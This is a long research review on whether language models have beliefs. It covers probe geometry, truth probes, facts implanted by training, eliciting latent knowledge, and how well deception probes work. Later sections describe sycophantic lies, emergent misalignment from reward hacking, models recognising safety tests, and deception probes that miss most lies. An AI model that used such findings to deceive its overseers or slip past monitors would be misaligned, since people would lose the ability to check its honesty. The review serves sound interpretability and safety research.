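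Even this candidate is doubtful as a belief about three possibilities. Qwen's accuracy at recognising text from the second-person corner was only 0.07, yet 78% of the examples near a corner were near this one. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex, probably a default state with no particular meaning. That leaves two meaningful corners, which form a line, and Levinson had excluded lines from the search because they cannot be distinguished from an ordinary linear feature. The group also failed the test of the interior, which is where a model would be if it were unsure between the possibilities.

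The labels are open to question. According to separate automatic descriptions of the individual latents, the latent that dominates the third-person corner responds to programming terms, and the one that dominates the first-person corner responds to charities and donations. Both sets of descriptions could be partly right, since code is often impersonal and appeals for donations often use "we". But "probably first person" and "probably about a charity" are different interpretations of the model's state, and the geometry supports neither over the other.

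### A hidden variable planted in text

Because the hidden states behind natural text are unknown, Jerpelea added a known one to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at a time, and the active direction was the hidden state. The directions were arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average.

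An exact belief update is possible in this set-up because Jerpelea can ask Gemma how likely each token would be under each of the eight influences. If *b*(*i*) is the current belief in state *i*, the new belief in state *j* after token *x* is proportional to

[sum over *i* of *b*(*i*) × T(*i*, *j*)] × P(*x* | text so far, influence *j*)

T(*i*, *j*) is the probability of moving from *i* to *j*. The update is the same as for an ordinary HMM, except that the probability of each token also depends on the text. To keep the formula exact, Jerpelea recomputed Gemma's activations from the plain text before each new token, so that earlier influences could affect later words only through the words already written.

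A transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the documents alone. A probe identified the hidden state correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. The probe recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control transformer trained on text without the ring.

The control also learned from text with a hidden variable, so it has beliefs too, but it does not know the ring. Knowing the ring helps when the hidden state changes, because an observer then has to consider only two new states instead of seven. Ruling out the other five provides log(7/2), or about 1.25 nats, of information. Each token supplies only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so knowing the ring provides as much information as reading roughly 13 to 25 tokens.

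This advantage is evidence of belief updating, because it comes from combining an earlier belief with the rule for how states change. A network that only recognised the style of recent words would not have it. The effect is small. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the network, so it is unknown whether the network's predictions depend on the part of the activations that the probe reads.

Jerpelea also made the planted variable deliberately obscure, choosing eight unrelated directions whose influence would be hard to notice, without regard to their meaning. A reader of the documents would see ordinary, slightly odd web text. If the transformer does track the probability of each state, it has something like a belief state about a variable for which readers of the text have no concept. Jerpelea can interpret the variable only because Jerpelea planted it.

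### The geometry of beliefs and the geometry of concepts

Jerpelea also distinguishes belief geometry from the geometry of a concept, which researchers can easily confuse because both are arrangements of points in the same activations. Belief geometry has one point for each position in a text, showing how probable each state is at that position. The geometry of a concept has one point for each possible value of the concept, and together the points show how the network arranges those values relative to one another.

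Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about the days of the week, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages lay in order around a loop. When they moved an activation along the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days.

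The loop of days of the week is human-meaningful and affects the model's output, but it is not a belief geometry. The belief that today is equally likely to be Monday or Thursday is a point in a seven-cornered simplex, halfway between the Monday and Thursday corners. The loop has no point for this belief, because halfway from Monday to Thursday on the loop lies between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Jerpelea asked whether the way a hidden variable changes can shape the geometry of its values in a network's activations. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order when plotted along their two main directions of variation, but this alone doesn't show that the network arranged the states in a ring. Just after a change of state, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. These traces pull each average towards its neighbours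 and would produce a ring even if the network arranged the states in no particular way.

To remove this effect, Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first change. The ring disappeared from the main directions, but a search for the best-fitting circle still found one that explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages. The true order of the eight states fitted best out of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring. In the control transformers, the true order did not stand out from the others.

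The circle accounts for a modest part of the geometry. For any positions of the eight averages, the share of their variation that a circle explains has a mean of two sevenths, or about 29%, across all orderings. The true ring explains about nine percentage points more than that. This is evidence that a variable's dynamics can influence how a network arranges that variable's values, but it does not show which state the network assigns a high probability at any point in a text.

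### How far the studies support a belief reading

The studies differ in how much the researchers knew about the correct belief and in who gave the possibilities a meaning.

| Study | Source of the correct belief | Source of the possibilities' meaning | Does intervening change the output as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | The chosen distribution of numbers | Ordinary statistics | Yes, along the curve |
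| Dai and colleagues | The HMM's matrices | None beyond the tokens each state favours | At later layers in Qwen3-1.7B, but not in OLMo-2-1B |
| Levinson | None | Descriptions by another language model | Above the controls for one group |
| Jerpelea | The planted variable and Gemma's probabilities | None, by design | Not tested |

The number experiment gives the best evidence for a state that people can read, because the mean and spread are familiar quantities and moving the activations changes the forecast accordingly, but it lacks evidence about confidence. Dai and colleagues had exact probabilities for comparison, but found that a window of recent tokens often described the models better than a running belief did. Jerpelea's text is closer to natural language, and the comparison with the control isolates a small effect of belief updating. Levinson's study offers the weakest evidence, but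 it is the only one to examine hidden states that a model may have learned from real text without a researcher's help.

Another approach starts with concepts that people already use. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They treated the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each number, as the model's belief. A linear probe predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.9 points, using activations recorded while the model read the story without being asked any question. Steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings for sadness and anger and lowered its ratings for happiness.

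These results are good evidence that the model represents emotional tone in a form that people can read and change. But the study uses the model's own answers as the standard of correctness, so it cannot show that the model's beliefs are accurate. The ratings are also not probabilities, and averaging them can hide uncertainty. The average may be 5 out of 10 for happiness both when the model assigns nearly all its probability to a story being bittersweet and when it splits its probability between joyful and miserable. A probe trained on the average would not distinguish these cases.

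## Attempts to read what a language model holds true

By late 2026, researchers could fit a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones across subjects as different as logic and fiction. They could also train a model on a false statement until it functioned much like the model's ordinary knowledge. Both results concern statements that people understand, but a predictor's belief state, such as a probability of 0.8 on hidden state 2, may not correspond to any such statement. Whether the two results show that a model has beliefs depends on what role a state must play to count as a belief.

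### Criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to have the right answer. It should be coherent, so that a reading of 0.9 for "Paris is in France" goes with about 0.1 for "Paris is not in France", and rewording a statement does not change its reading. It should be uniform, meaning that the same decoding method works for cities, numbers and plants. The model should also use the representation to produce its output.

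They look inside the model because the usual way of measuring a person's degree of belief does not work on it. An economist can pay a forecaster 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not, where *x* is the probability the forecaster announces. Someone whose real credence is *q* then expects to earn

1 − *q*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *q*)*x*²

This is greatest when *x* = *q*, so an honest report maximizes it. A language model cannot receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about receiving it.

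Chalmers wants to identify both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes toward them. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they change, such as the goal of winning a chess game and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win it. Ordinary probes cannot produce such a log, because each one detects only a proposition that a researcher chose in advance. Chalmers cites a partial remedy from 2024, in which Feng and colleagues fitted separate probes for names, countries and which name goes with which country, then combined the readings into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method covers only belief-like states, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend it to goals.

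Interpretationists, who follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think a system can have beliefs without having any particular internal state. In the version that Smolin and Wilder (2026) discuss in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if it acts as one would predict of a rational agent that had them. But predicting an action requires both a belief and a desire. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can safely assume an animal wants to eat and to avoid being eaten, whereas we don't know what a language model wants, if anything. A chatbot's assertions are also nearly its only actions, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which assertion it believes.

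### Does a probability on a hidden state qualify?

Suppose a probe on a Mess3 network gives a probability of 0.8 for state 2, the state that favours the token B. If the probe's readings match those of an ideal observer, the process is in state 2 at 80% of the positions where the reading is 0.8. This accuracy is relative to the HMM that the designers ran, since other three-state HMMs produce the same strings.

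Coherence is a weaker test here than it appears. The correct beliefs always add up to one, and linear regression with a constant term preserves a fixed sum, so the three readings will add up to one whatever the network does. Individual readings can still fall below 0 or above 1, as happens with the additive states in the middle of a transformer. Uniformity hardly applies, because the probe covers one subject and a different process would need a new probe. The reading partly passes the test of use, because steering with a suitable probe changed the next prediction as intended, but the experiment did not cover later predictions.

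Chalmers's criterion requires a proposition. "The process is in the state that favours B" expresses one that anyone can understand, so 0.8 can be a credence in it. Chalmers would also allow attitudes about hidden states that nobody can describe, because he accepts propositions that our language cannot express and suggests inventing notation for them. Such an attitude could be a belief in his generalised sense without being human-meaningful.

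An interpretationist would judge a belief ascription by what it predicts. In Mess3, a belief of 0.8 in state 2 implies that the next token is B with probability 0.114 + 0.659 × 0.8, or about 0.64. If the network gives B that probability, the ascription succeeds, but so does the simpler ascription that the network expects B with that probability. Ascribing a belief about the hidden state adds something only when it explains more than the current prediction, as it would for "10" and "01" in the Zero-One-Random process.

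### How far truth probes carry over

Most studies score a truth probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of five kinds of material: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fictional stories, and ethical or unethical conduct. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the team asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the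 model switched to the expert's choice.

A probe trained on every kind of material at once did well on all of them, including sycophancy, so a widely shared direction exists even though training on one kind does not find it. But the sycophantic answers may not deserve the label "lie". A person who learns that a mathematician favours another answer may honestly change their mind, and a truth probe that rated the new answer as true would then be identifying the belief correctly.

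Steering the model along the shared direction slightly lowered its performance, while steering along directions specific to one kind of material raised its confidence in correct answers. The most uniform representation of truth that Ying and colleagues found may therefore not be the one the model uses.

Their work also undermines a common argument for separate kinds of truth, that probes for different subjects point in different directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations barely vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) on directions with variances of 100 and 0.01. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, which makes them look like opposites. Weighting each direction by its variance gives (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, and the probes will rank most statements alike. The weighted cosine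 predicted probe transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

Probes for truth can also fail on negated statements, depending on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Only probes from the middle layers onwards handled both kinds.

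The product of two labels explains the reversal. The first label, *t*, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, *p*, is −1 if the statement contains "not" and +1 otherwise. Their product is +1 exactly when the city is in the country named, so a probe that reads it gets every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. At layer 7, a direction for this product explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction for truth explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the truth direction explained more than the product direction. The early layers thus seem to represent whether the city is in the country, which the model later uses to compute whether the statement is true.

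Truth probes were less reliable on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different direction. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, which was then almost perpendicular to the original in many layers. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites other work in which paraphrases and typos disturbed truth probes.

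### The first truth directions

Herrmann and Levinstein recount the history of these problems. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs without giving the probe any correct answers. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction whose readings for the two statements added up to about one, without both being near one half.

If a probe reads a model's beliefs, its readings for two versions of a question, one ending in "True" and the other in "False", should add up to one. But many features other than beliefs also meet this condition. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "True" version and 0 to the "False" version when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its two readings would always add up to one, even though it only detects whether the question mentions an animal. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues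 made this objection in 2023, arguing that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency condition.

Training probes on correct answers did not make them reliable. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had reported accurate probes, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues was also unreliable on negations.

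Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported linear directions in model activations that separated true from false statements and carried over between topics. To test directly whether a model used these directions, they altered its activations along them while it judged whether statements were true, and this changed its answers. In some cases, though, the direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements.

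*How High Is 0.6?* rechecks these directions against a baseline that uses only the wording of a statement. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the baseline managed 49%, so wording cannot explain that transfer. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements scored 7% on a model with 13 billion weights and 55% on one with 70 billion, while the baseline scored 0%. The smaller model's probe behaved almost exactly as if it detected whether the first number was larger, which would make it right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" statement.

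### What is so and what a speaker would say

A text predictor learns from what people write, so the world affects its training data only through what people believe or want others to believe. Researchers can confidently label statements as true or false only when the facts are settled, and in those cases the true statements are nearly always the ones a well-informed speaker would make. A probe trained on these labels could therefore be detecting either truth or what a well-informed speaker would say.

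A short calculation shows when a predictor has a reason to keep the two apart. Suppose a statement is true with probability *c*, and a writer who discusses it gets it right with probability *r*. The writer asserts it with probability

*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

If a statement is certainly true but a writer is right only 80% of the time, the probability that the writer asserts it is 0.8. The probability is also 0.8 if the writer is always right but the statement is only 80% likely to be true. Suppose the writer asserts the statement, and a second, equally reliable writer independently takes up the same question. The second writer will agree with probability 0.8 in the first case and with certainty in the second. A predictor that kept only the probability of an assertion could not distinguish the two cases.

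Tracking truth separately can therefore help a model predict text by many different writers. It stops helping where nearly all writers share the same error, since the model can then predict what they write without representing that it is wrong.

Two of Ying and colleagues' results bear on the confound. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in Tolkien's story, but any reader of the book would assert it. Probes trained on such statements transferred well to empirical facts, which suggests that they follow something like correctness by the standards of the subject at hand. In the other experiment, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies because such statements broke the role. A probe that followed truth would then score near 0, and one that followed the role would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary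 material scored close to 0.5, so they followed neither reliably.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures and tested statements that the figures would have believed but that are false. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, should assert that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, as scientists of his time believed. The researchers compared these statements with other false statements on the same topics that the character would also have rejected. They scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

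Prompting made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time but hardly changed the truth readings. The researchers then tried three kinds of further training. The first trained the model on 300 answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, is a longer procedure that also had the model describe itself as the character. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

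| Training | Shift in the probe's reading of false claims towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows concern claims that the character would have believed. In the last row, the probe figure covers falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two cover a wider range of false claims. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable, but they show that behaviour and probe readings can diverge. Open Character Training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift in the probe readings.

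These results count against the idea that a truth probe just reads whatever the model is about to say. Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a probe for whether the character would endorse a statement, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The truth probe might still read what a well-informed modern speaker would say. After the model was trained on answers in character, the probe's reading for claims people once believed was 0.43. Training had raised it by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above the reading for an ordinary falsehood. The probe therefore gives plausible errors partly true readings, as it would if it measured how likely people are to make a statement. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

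Another approach defines belief as the answer a model gives when nothing prompts it to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a model's "default belief" to be the answer that its ordinary assistant character gives in all five attempts, and drops any question on which that answer is wrong. This is a reasonable way to test whether a probe can still detect the default belief when the model plays a role, but it cannot show whether the probe tracks the truth or the assistant's opinion, because the two agree on every remaining question.

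### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a model to accept a false statement of their choosing. They then know what the model should believe and can compare that statement with ordinary knowledge. Early methods edited the weights thought to store a fact. Chalmers describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its advice for people who wanted to see the tower was to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name.

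*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of editing with two alternatives. One was a system prompt, chosen from 20 persuasive candidates, that presented the false fact as true. The other was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. The 24 false facts tested ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

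Their tests overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and should allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. It should also keep defending the claim when challenged. Prompting and document training both led models to apply most of the false facts in related tasks, whereas direct editing did poorly. Only document training produced beliefs that withstood challenges. The trained models usually kept the false belief when told that someone had just trained them on something false, and when they debated another model. On a smaller set of facts, longer reasoning made little difference.

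The exceptions were the most absurd facts. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On an interpretationist view, it is unclear what this model believes about gravity, since neither belief in the law nor rejection of it predicts all of the model's behaviour.

The probe results show why accuracy on ordinary statements is not enough to validate a truth probe. A standard probe rated most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, in both trained and prompted models, even though the prompted models often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then searched for any linear direction that separated false from true. These directions identified most of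 the false facts. They failed on all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended, and on three of five about earlier events.

A probe's ability to distinguish a fact does not show that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the stricter probe may have detected traces of that difference.

Prompting flipped the truth readings in this study but barely moved them in the role-play study. Much of the difference probably arises because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued that a particular fact was true, while the role-play prompts described a character, which a model can play without receiving new evidence about the aether.

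Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to deepen a model's belief in facts stated in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag that stated the fact, so that the model would learn to treat anything in the tag as known. They then put new facts in the tag. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source.

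On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Part of this rise reflects a change in how the model attributes facts. In the main tests, when the original model went along with a tagged fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, and such answers count as failures. The trained model was more likely than models trained on a single fact to back down when a user challenged it.

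Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating activations in the middle layers into the words those activations would make most likely if passed to the output. In the original model, a false fact in the tag brought up words such as "false" and "wrong", but in the trained model it did so no more than a true fact did. Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model further, rewarding high belief rates. Scores rose, but they warn that the measure then becomes less trustworthy, because a model can learn to pass a test of belief without acquiring the belief.

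Even when a model answers direct questions as though it holds a belief, that belief may not have the effects researchers expect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanting a belief through synthetic documents did not prevent the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

### Degrees of belief and the rules of probability

Truth probes mostly provide evidence about which statements a model ranks as true, and little about how confident it is. A logistic probe computes a score, the log-odds, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a credence. A reading of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39. Doubling all the probe's weights doubles the log-odds and raises the reading to about 0.94, but leaves the direction, the ranking of statements and the AUROC unchanged. The size of the weights depends partly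 on how the researcher trained the probe, so a reading of 0.8 is not a credence of 0.8 unless further tests show that it behaves like one.

One such test is the law of total probability. If a model gives a 30% chance that a suspect was in town, it might give a 50% chance of guilt if the suspect was there and 10% if not. Its overall chance of guilt should then be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this rule to the judgments of seven leading models and found that the most and least coherent differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent violations depended on the question, not on how long the model reasoned, and were a sign of a wrong answer. These results concern the judgments that models give, so they don't show whether probabilities decoded from activations would be more coherent.

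People break the same rule, and we still say they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a system be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

### The case for real beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the familiar argument that language models lack beliefs because all they do is predict words. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps them survive and reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a language model predict text.

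Smolin and Wilder provide strong behavioural evidence. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. The researchers asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three required a probability and 13 required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

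They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1 could explain all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where β is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The values of α and β can differ between questions, but *z* belongs to the case. If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, *z* inferred from some answers should predict the others.

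For the most capable models, the formula's predictions put two outputs in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. They also remained accurate for kinds of decision and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. The answers of weaker models were much harder to predict.

The researchers also presented equivalent choices in different words. Suppose missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as a needless test, which counts as a loss of 1. If the patient has the disease with probability *p*, the expected loss is 2*p* from skipping the test and 1 − *p* from doing it, so testing is better when *p* is above one third. A bet that wins two points or loses one has the same threshold. The strongest model examined, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the right threshold however the choice was worded. Weaker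 models often had a higher threshold when the choice was worded as a bet.

This evidence avoids two weaknesses of truth probes. The questions have uncertain answers, so they test degrees of belief. The same number also explains both a model's statements and its choices. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, this is evidence of coherence and use, although Smolin and Wilder did not look for *z* inside the models.

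We cannot tell from the 16 answers whether the belief is about the patient or about what a competent doctor would say, because either belief would produce the same answers. Chalmers considers this a difficult question for language models generally, since producing words is most of what they do. He thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond the words. For many practical purposes, a stable opinion about what a competent doctor would say is as useful as an opinion about the patient, but the two differ when doctors are wrong.

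A degree of belief may belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had just produced. Two copies of a model with identical weights and the same evidence can therefore reach different degrees of belief, and a probability measured in one conversation may not hold in the next.

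## What goes wrong when an internal state is assumed to be readable

Developers would like to use a model's internal states to decide how far to trust it. They could check for knowledge that the model's answers may not show. For example, some developers train a model to "unlearn" hazardous material and then test whether it can still answer questions on the subject. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Reading a model's beliefs could also expose deception, if the model asserts something it represents as false, and could support a claim that the model is safe. Good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

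For all of these purposes, the reading has to be right in cases where nobody can check the answer another way. A probe that is accurate on questions with known answers may still be wrong in those cases.

### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A predictor is given the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

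A "reporter" is trained to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in plain language. Training requires correct answers, which people can supply only for cases they understand. Two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A direct translator puts into words whatever the predictor's state contains about the diamond. A human simulator works out what the video will show and gives the answer a person would give after watching it. The two disagree only when the tampering would fool a person, and the training data include no correctly labelled cases of that kind.

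Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and tampering fools them into mislabeling 50. The human simulator can reproduce every label, while training penalizes the direct translator for 50 correct answers.

One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that imitates the viewers would then be less accurate. But a reporter could instead imitate the best-informed person available, and it would still fail when the tampering relied on physics that nobody understands.

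Christiano and colleagues are looking for a method that works in the worst case, and they do not claim that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. Early experiments were fairly encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer anyway, but the researchers in that experiment already knew the right answers.

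### Cells and gliders

The two reporters are hardest to tell apart when the predictor and the person describe the world in different terms, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. They give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

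In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain these counts in terms of familiar objects. One such object is the glider, which has five cells and travels diagonally. The predictor has the exact rules and a probability for every possible history of the grid, but it has no variable for "glider".

Suppose two objects collide and leave five live cells in a block. A person who knows of no five-cell object except the glider might give it a probability of 0.9. But five cells can also form a "boat", which never moves. The predictor has followed the collision cell by cell, and the histories that end in a boat have a total probability of 0.95, while those that end in a glider have 0.05.

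When asked whether there is a glider, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories with the glider's pattern of cells and answers 0.05, while the human simulator answers 0.9. The count stays at five whether or not there is a glider, until a glider leaves the block. This can take about 4,000 steps because a glider moves one cell every four steps. If five cells then disappear from one block and appear in the next, the person is sure it was a glider and both reporters give that answer with certainty, so a training set made up of such settled cases cannot distinguish the two reporters.

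Even if training favours the simpler reporter, that reporter may not be the translator. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, whereas the simulator needs only the rules people use, such as "size five, moves diagonally". The pattern for a glider is short, but if everyday objects consisted of millions of cells, as our own consist of vast numbers of atoms, the patterns could take far more space than the rules. Training would then favour the simulator.

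The predictor's state in this example is an ideal belief state in the technical sense, but it has no entry for the one thing people want to know. Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be this simple. They worry more about networks whose variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

### When truth and the given answer coincide

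Researchers can decode a state accurately and still mislabel it. When researchers looked for black and white discs in a model trained on Othello, they got poor results, which suggested trying other labels. If two variables agree in all the data used to fit a probe, there is no such sign that the label is wrong.

A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what the model is about to say. When a model answers honestly, the two are the same, so a probe fitted only on honest answers could be following either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) separates them by testing models that answer falsely. At the final layer, probes fitted on honest behaviour had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked almost every false answer above the true one. Probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the activations did distinguish truth from falsehood,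 but the first set of probes had learned to read something else. Fixing the problem required examples of deception with known answers, which a developer is least likely to have for the deception that matters most.

### How often deception probes are wrong

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. The probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception they had not been trained on. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they missed 1–5% of deceptive responses.

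Lies are fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary chat. A monitor may also have to distinguish them from honest answers in similar situations, where even a probe with a high AUROC can make many errors. If the probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many lies the probe misses at a given false alarm rate. The table assumes that the probe flags 1% of honest answers and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive.

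| AUROC | Deceptive answers missed | Flagged answers that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.96 | 44% | 5% |
| 0.374 | 99.7% | 0.03% |

Even the best probe in the table produces about ten false alarms for every lie it catches, because honest answers are so much more common. That may be acceptable if a person or another model reviews the flagged answers, but a flag alone would be poor evidence of deception.

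Studies have observed the case in the last row. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites one study that found an AUROC of 0.374 for prompted deception, and another in which deception probes averaged 0.376 outside their original domain after the models were trained further. That training rewarded answers a program could check and never rewarded a model for evading the probe. The results varied widely across the four models (standard deviation 0.261). Reversing the probe would not solve the problem, because it would then fail in the conditions where it used to work.

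Detecting deception with a probe is difficult partly because deception takes many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and reports that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the layer did. Choosing the best general-purpose probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. In tests on synthetic data, specialised probes often did better even when chosen in advance, provided the kind of deception was known. This result is therefore more useful to a developer worried about one particular kind of lie than to someone who does not know which kind to expect.

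### Putting activations into words

A probe tests only for what its designer chose. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Researchers call such models activation oracles. Their answers depend on how the questions are worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their own oracles by about ten points in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up explanations.

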